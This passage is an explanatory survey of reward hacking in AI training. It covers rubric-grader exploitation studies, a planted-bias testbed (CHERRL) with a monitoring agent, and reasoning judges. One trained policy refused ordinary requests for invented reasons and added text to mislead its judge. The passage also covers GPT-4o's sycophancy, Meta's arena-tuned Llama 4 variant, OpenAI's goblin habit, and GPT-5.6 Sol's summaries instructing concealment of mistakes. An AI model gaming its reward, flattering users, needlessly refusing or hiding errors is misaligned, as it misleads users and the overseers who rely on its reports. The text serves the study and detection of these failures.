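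A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers using the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward came from the grader. On the untrained policy's answers, the strong grader matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of the weak grader's errors were giving credit when it shouldn't have, which is the only kind of error a policy can exploit to raise its reward. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused it on 4.4%.

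A rising reward mixes real improvement with exploited mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the policy 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions. They listed every criterion that the grader credited in the later version but not in the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

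Suppose the grader newly credits the letter to the dizzy patient with naming the symptoms that mean she should call today (weight 0.7) and with explaining why the tablet makes her dizzy (weight 0.3). If all three panel judges find the explanation but none finds the symptoms, the rate is 70%. The measure is cautious, because the rate would be zero if even one judge had found the symptoms.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
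|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

An inaccurate grader gives some undeserved credit even before the policy has learned anything, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. The rise probably happened both because the policy wrote more answers that misled the grader and because its real improvements were running out, which made undeserved credit a larger share of the new credit. In medicine with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 over 250 steps and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the grader's own reward kept rising.

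Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, were similar. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper says this policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the figures give about a fifth.) With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak grader therefore still improved the policy overall, but stopping around step 200 would have been better.

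Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three ways to misread a criterion

The four main runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote a sentence on what the grader had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, shown here with examples for the patient's letter:

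| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for fainting and chest pain as reasons to call, and the letter mentions only fainting |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the tablet causes dizziness, and the letter says only that dizziness is a known side effect |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks for advice to call before stopping the tablet, and the letter says that the clinic welcomes questions |

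The instructions already told graders to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it, so clearer instructions might not prevent the first error. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in rubric checking generally, not in one model. But some of the similarity may come from their method, since the same models described and sorted every case.

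### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three leading models every 25 steps is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable those same answers would be if the policy saw only the question. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

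$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

Here each logarithm is an average over the pieces of text in the answer $y$. If the average is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical piece of text is about 74% as probable without the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

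Within each run, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training reward always peaked at or near the end. For the weak medical grader and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, while picking the version with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap was therefore an accurate signal, but using it made only a small difference in these runs.

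It works because answers written with the rubric in view score well on it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model about 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, roughly twice the highest score that training with the weak grader reached without it. For the same reason, the gap can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though those policies had such a fault.

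### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of answers to medical questions, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
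|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics are a likely explanation, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Even a grader that applied them without error could therefore reward overly long answers. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

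A better grader reduced the harm. The overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The remaining decline is harder to attribute to misread criteria.

The judges without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it favours the untrained model, and a patient might weigh completeness differently. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation from rubric weights is only correlational, since they did not retrain a policy with better-balanced rubrics. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to correctness and things to avoid, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the policy had trained on other rubrics, so the smaller fall doesn't prove the explanation.

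### A bias added on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which of a judge's biases the policy will find, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses the model Qwen3.5-27B in two roles. One copy grades the answer against a rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer contains a chosen feature. A policy with 4 billion parameters then trains on

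$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature}$$

where the feature term is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers call the rubric score the clean reward. It still has whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B has, but when two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps themselves, their scores differed from it by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

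The four features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tested each one on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct, for eight runs in total. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step when both the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers had passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. An average bonus of 0.10, for example, means that a fifth of all answers contain the feature. The onset therefore marks when the feature spread, which may not be when answers started to get worse.

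| Feature | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Fixed layout | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

In the six runs with hacking, the total reward kept rising after the onset while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

### Why one bias took 400 steps longer than another

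Wang and colleagues explain the spread by how often each feature already appeared in good answers. They compared successful answers, those with a clean reward above 0.5, to the rest, using only the first 60 steps, before any onset. The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of the others contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

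That was the ratio for self-praise on VerInstruct, which had the latest onset. The warm closing on HealthBench had the earliest onset and a ratio of 1.02. Within each dataset, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. Training makes whole answers more or less probable, so a feature that tends to occur in poor answers becomes rarer along with them, and the bonus first has to overcome that decline. When a feature is equally common in good and poor answers, there is no such decline to overcome.

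Six runs are a small sample for a rule of this kind, and the ratio depends on which steps are measured. For the layout on VerInstruct, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. For the chosen words on HealthBench, the onset came earlier with a larger bonus, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5, and step 70 with 1.0.

In the two runs without hacking, the policy may seldom have earned the bonus, because warm closings are rare in instruction-following tasks and the layout is rare in medical answers. This probably explains the lack of hacking. The researchers suspect longer training would have changed the result, but did not test it.

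*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) quantifies a similar idea by multiplying how often a policy already writes a certain kind of empty answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With rates of 4% and 10%, the policy in that study would get about one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over 300 steps. A policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge after a similar number of undeserved rewards. A judge's worst error may therefore do no harm if the policy never writes an answer that triggers it, but the error can become dangerous when the developer changes the policy but not the judge.

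Once a policy had started producing a feature, the feature usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The layout was the exception, probably because it was hard to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the words every time but the layout only 66% of the time. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

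### What the hacking cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on the skills that they had trained. IFBench is a separate test of instruction following.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | No hacking |
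| Bonus for a warm closing | No hacking | 43.2 |

Every bias led to worse results than clean training. On instruction following, all three hacked policies ended up worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and closings only reduced the gain from training, while the bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than the untrained model.

A general test could easily miss this. On the chatbot test Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained policy. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits, though differences this small could be chance.

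### Finding the onset in training logs

CHERRL gives the time of each onset, so researchers can also use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built a monitoring agent, a language model that can search the training logs and run calculations. The agent can access the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not how much of a score came from the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, and measures how common that shortcut was at different steps to narrow down when it started to spread.

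The better of the agent's two versions came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs. In the layout run it was 82 steps late. The layout spread so gradually, however, that the twelve pairs of thresholds gave dates from step 301 to step 443, and the agent's answer fell inside that range. Its errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 for a general-purpose coding agent using the same underlying model, so the search procedure seems to have helped. Simpler monitors, which looked at 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Each search by the agent cost about five cents.

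All six logs contained hacking, so the test could not measure false alarms. The agent's other version dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but misdiagnosed it as a formatting template. The added features were also fairly easy to spot in the text. An agent would have much less to count if a policy slowly learned to state doubtful medical claims with more confidence.

### Judges that copy the gold judge's reasoning

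In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether training works better with a judge that reasons before scoring. (This team, from Meta and Yale, is not the one that built Skywork's dataset.) Like Gao and colleagues, they used one model as the gold judge, in this case GPT-OSS-120B. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict its scores. Some of these judges returned a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then learned to match its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

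Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty, tested at four strengths with the largest judge, did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising. The judges' accuracy doesn't explain the difference:

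| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold score fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Gold score fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Gold score fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Gold score kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Gold score kept rising |

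Agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14B model with rubrics, and the policy trained against it would have hacked it. Reasoning was not enough either, unless it imitated the gold judge's reasoning and was fairly long. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning produced weaker policies, and when the reasoning judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, its policies got worse as training went on.

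### Answers that misled the gold judge

Judged by gold scores, training with the reasoning judges succeeded. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which led Liu and colleagues to read the answers. The highest-scoring policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had largely stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests for invented reasons and added text that misled the judge about whether refusing was right. All 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern.

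In early trials, the researchers saw answers written to win a high score. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about such answers, but it still missed them.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer edition of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, used a related form of deception to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

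GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both OpenAI models, so this transfer doesn't show that judges from other companies would overrate the same answers. The other two policies, built on Qwen models, scored much lower on the benchmark.

The researchers attribute the reasoning judges' success to the detailed supervision that the gold judge's reasoning provides. The results in the table could also arise because a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may pick up the same weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool it would also fool the gold judge. Judges trained without that reasoning would have different weaknesses, and exploiting those would lower the gold score. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

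### What a stronger judge changes

In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the clearest benefit of a stronger judge is that it misreads fewer answers. Undeserved credit fell to about a seventh, and the exploitation rate stopped rising. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that hacking began later with larger judges, and Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reward models allow more optimisation.

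A judge model does not supply criteria that its rubric lacks. It can also have a consistent preference of its own, and CHERRL shows how quickly a policy can adopt a feature that a judge reliably rewards. Wang and colleagues used the same judge model throughout, so their runs don't show whether a stronger model would have fewer such preferences.

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong grader that kept exploitation low in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but as the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment it accepted refusals as excellent answers. The difference may be partly due to the task, because a judge that has to find a particular symptom in a letter is probably harder to fool than one giving an overall mark. Training length may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs lasted about 475 steps, while the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment took over only after 700 or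 more. This comparison is loose because steps in the two experiments are not equivalent. But a developer who stopped either of the self-praise runs in CHERRL at step 450 would also have seen no sign of exploitation.

### Small policies and gold judges made from models

Nearly all of these policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models have. The exploitation rate rose by about as much at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, which suggests that the problem does not disappear with size, at least over that range. It is still unclear whether a much larger policy would find a judge's weaknesses sooner, or would exploit them less because it can earn the reward by doing the task well. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

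The gold standards in these experiments are also models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel of three judges on about 6,400 criteria that medical and scientific experts had marked. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts. Each judge scored about 80, and so did the panel's unanimous rejections, so requiring all three to agree brought no visible gain. Elsewhere in the study, the judges agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. The two results use different measures and different answers, but high agreement with mediocre accuracy is what one would expect from the shared errors that Kohli measured in juries. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about 80, so some of the credit counted as exploited may be credit that the panel wrongly refused.

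*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a remedy for reward hacking, defends the use of an imperfect gold judge. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gold score fall while the training score rises. A gap that widens during training is therefore real evidence of hacking. But this argument holds only if the bias stays fixed, and a policy in training can produce more and more of what a judge overrates. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training score and the gold score rose together, and the researchers discovered the deception only by reading the answers.

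## Failures in deployed products

Researchers can tell when a policy starts to exploit a judge if they planted a flaw in that judge or kept a better one out of training. A company training a chatbot for the public usually has neither advantage. It may first learn of a fault from users' complaints, and then has to reconstruct the cause from its training records. OpenAI has published two such investigations of ChatGPT. A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 concerns a related problem, tuning a model to win the public's votes.

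### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how memory was handled and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

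A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the dizzy patient tells ChatGPT that she has decided to stop taking her tablet. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal. A reply that praises her for listening to her body scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

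With a weight of 0.25, the honest reply scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. Raising the weight to 0.4 changes the scores to 0.68 and 0.72, so training now favours the flattering reply, even though the primary signal still scores the honest one higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

The person who gives the thumbs-up is also the person the reply flatters. Similarly, the workers who supplied Anthropic's helpfulness data tended to choose replies that matched their own views. A user may also give the thumbs-up as soon as she reads the reply, before she finds out what happens when she stops taking the tablet. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

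### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and let a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one. The results of both looked good. Experts at the company also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but it had not told these testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it.

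OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because such tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the reward signal and the test.

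OpenAI monitored early use of the update for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first post about the incident, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up.

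The combined score failed first, and the checks before release then missed the resulting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. It is unclear how much the new signal contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without that signal. It also gave no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it generally did.

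### A score for a different model

Three weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn visitors' votes into a score for each chatbot. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

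The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that Meta released for download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena added the downloadable model to its ranking a few days later. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that that model ranked 32nd on 12 April.

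LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than competing models' answers, and often contained emoticons. When LMArena corrected the scores for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Presentation therefore explains some of its success but probably not all, although the correction would not account for features LMArena had not measured, such as a warmer tone.

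The fall to 32nd place makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI (Epoch AI, *Llama 4 Maverick*).

LMArena complained that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the model for human preference. The submission did not explicitly break LMArena's rules, and Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

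The votes showed which answers visitors preferred, as intended, but the check failed because developers choosing a model saw the experimental version's score, not that of the model they could download. Meta has not explained how it trained the experimental version. It might have used a reward model fitted to arena votes, written the style into the instructions or picked the most popular of many versions, and it is impossible to tell which from the published contests.

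### The best of 27 versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated the third possibility in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They examined records of two million arena contests and collected more between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. A company could publish one model's result and withhold the rest. The researchers attributed 27 of these private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

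This is best-of-n selection with the public as the judge, and luck in the voting tends to make the highest score too high. The size of the excess is disputed. The paper's simulations give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation. LMArena calculates that a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

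Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real arena. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that this is ordinary statistical noise. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the difference between them, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17.

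But a developer can exploit noise of this size. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. With margins this wide, a company that entered 27 identical models could expect its best score to be about 21 points too high, as if a model that wins 50% of votes had won 53%. More votes would narrow the margins, which is partly why LMArena's estimate is lower.

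Variants also differ for reasons other than luck. In a second trial, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so luck may explain part of this gap too, but new votes will not remove a real difference. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that any substantial gain must come from a real improvement. That is true if the best model is the one visitors like most, but the Llama 4 variant suggests that visitors are partly responding to length and emoticons.

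LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This addresses lucky scores but not voters' preference for a certain style. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. When LMArena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, the programmer Simon Willison objected that hiding the other scores still encourages companies to game the system.

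Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena says that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer may use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The researchers say they learned of the practice only when they asked why the arena was showing one of their models so rarely.

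### Training on the arena's questions

A company that enters many models also collects more of the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%. About 7% of the questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of arena data in the training mixture. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the arena, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

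| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the arena. LMArena points out that no person voted in the experiment, so it shows only that the data helps with a language-model judge. The comparison with MMLU is also a weak test of overfitting, because practice in writing open-ended answers might make a model more useful without improving its multiple-choice score, which would produce the same pattern. Open-ended questions from a source other than the arena would have been a better test.

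### Goblins

OpenAI's second investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns a reward that applied to a small part of ChatGPT's use. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

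Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

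The instruction to be playful explains some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers that the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Training then made such answers more likely, much as the policies in CHERRL learned the features that Wang and colleagues had deliberately rewarded.

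### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the Nerdy instructions during training, and goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the instructions, it might triple from 0.03% to 0.09% without them. The same model weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others.

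The habit could also spread because OpenAI trains its models to imitate example answers, some of which came from earlier models. If a well-scored answer that mentions a goblin becomes an example, the next model learns to mention goblins whatever personality the user has chosen, and its own answers may become examples in turn. In the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

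In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training examples that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI addressed the problem in Codex, its coding tool, with a written instruction to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction keeps the words out of the answers without removing the model's tendency to use them.

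The score failed here, and the checks before release missed the problem because one goblin in one answer is harmless and might even improve it. A judge that reads a single answer can't tell that the same joke appears in thousands of others, so only a count across many answers would reveal the fault.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward. Answers that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in general. Replacing the goblin in an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring it again would separate the two explanations. The post also omits what kind of judge produced the reward, how much a goblin raised the score, and how much of the spread came from each route.

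### Instructions to conceal mistakes

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected behaviour by its models and linked one of them to rewards in training. That incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* from TRT Haber. When a task becomes too long for the model to process at once, the model writes a summary so that a fresh copy can continue. During reinforcement learning, some of these summaries began to include instructions to conceal mistakes, for example by disclosing something only if asked.

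Such instructions appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI concluded that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. This resembles the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The report doesn't identify the judge or explain how OpenAI reached its conclusion. All six incidents occurred in training or evaluation, and OpenAI found no harm to users. A monitoring system detected the summaries on 9 July, almost six weeks after the training run ended.

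## Testing a judge and repairing it during training

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward only after users had seen them. Developers would rather find out before training whether a judge is good enough, and repair it if it isn't. They usually test the judge's accuracy on pairs of answers where the better one is already known. This test takes little compute, but accuracy only sometimes predicts how good the policy will be after training, which is what developers want to know.

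### One right answer in four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge receives one right answer and three wrong ones, and passes if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of these items. A judge that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pass only 73% if its errors were independent. This probably partly explains why leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

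About 70% of the prompts come from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests developers run on finished models, which makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark predicts results on those tests or merely overlaps with them.

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders know which answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether each answer is accurate |
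| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as answering without the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applies a rubric, then a person checks every item |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers |

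The last domain includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0. The order is correct, but training on these scores would do more to make the policy produce "red" than to stop it from producing "brown".

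The factuality labels are the least reliable, because two language models can make the same mistake and the researchers only spot-checked the models' verdicts. Factuality is also one of the domains most similar to the example of the letter to the dizzy patient.

### What a benchmark score predicts

To see whether the benchmark scores were useful, Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models on seven tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated with their average test results at 0.87. Six of the seven tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, so the result is weaker evidence about advice and prose.

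The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models in turn. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the DPO level, so within that range the scores were of little use for predicting how well the policy would do.

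A reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even if both came from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using a high-scoring model's recipe instead of downloading that model. They report the best saved version of each policy, so their results would not show whether a policy improved early and then collapsed.

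### The same accuracy and opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse. It compares Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, with RRM-32B, a larger model specialised for judging. Both write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right verdict, wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right verdict, wrong reason, RRM-32B |
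|---|---|---|---|---|
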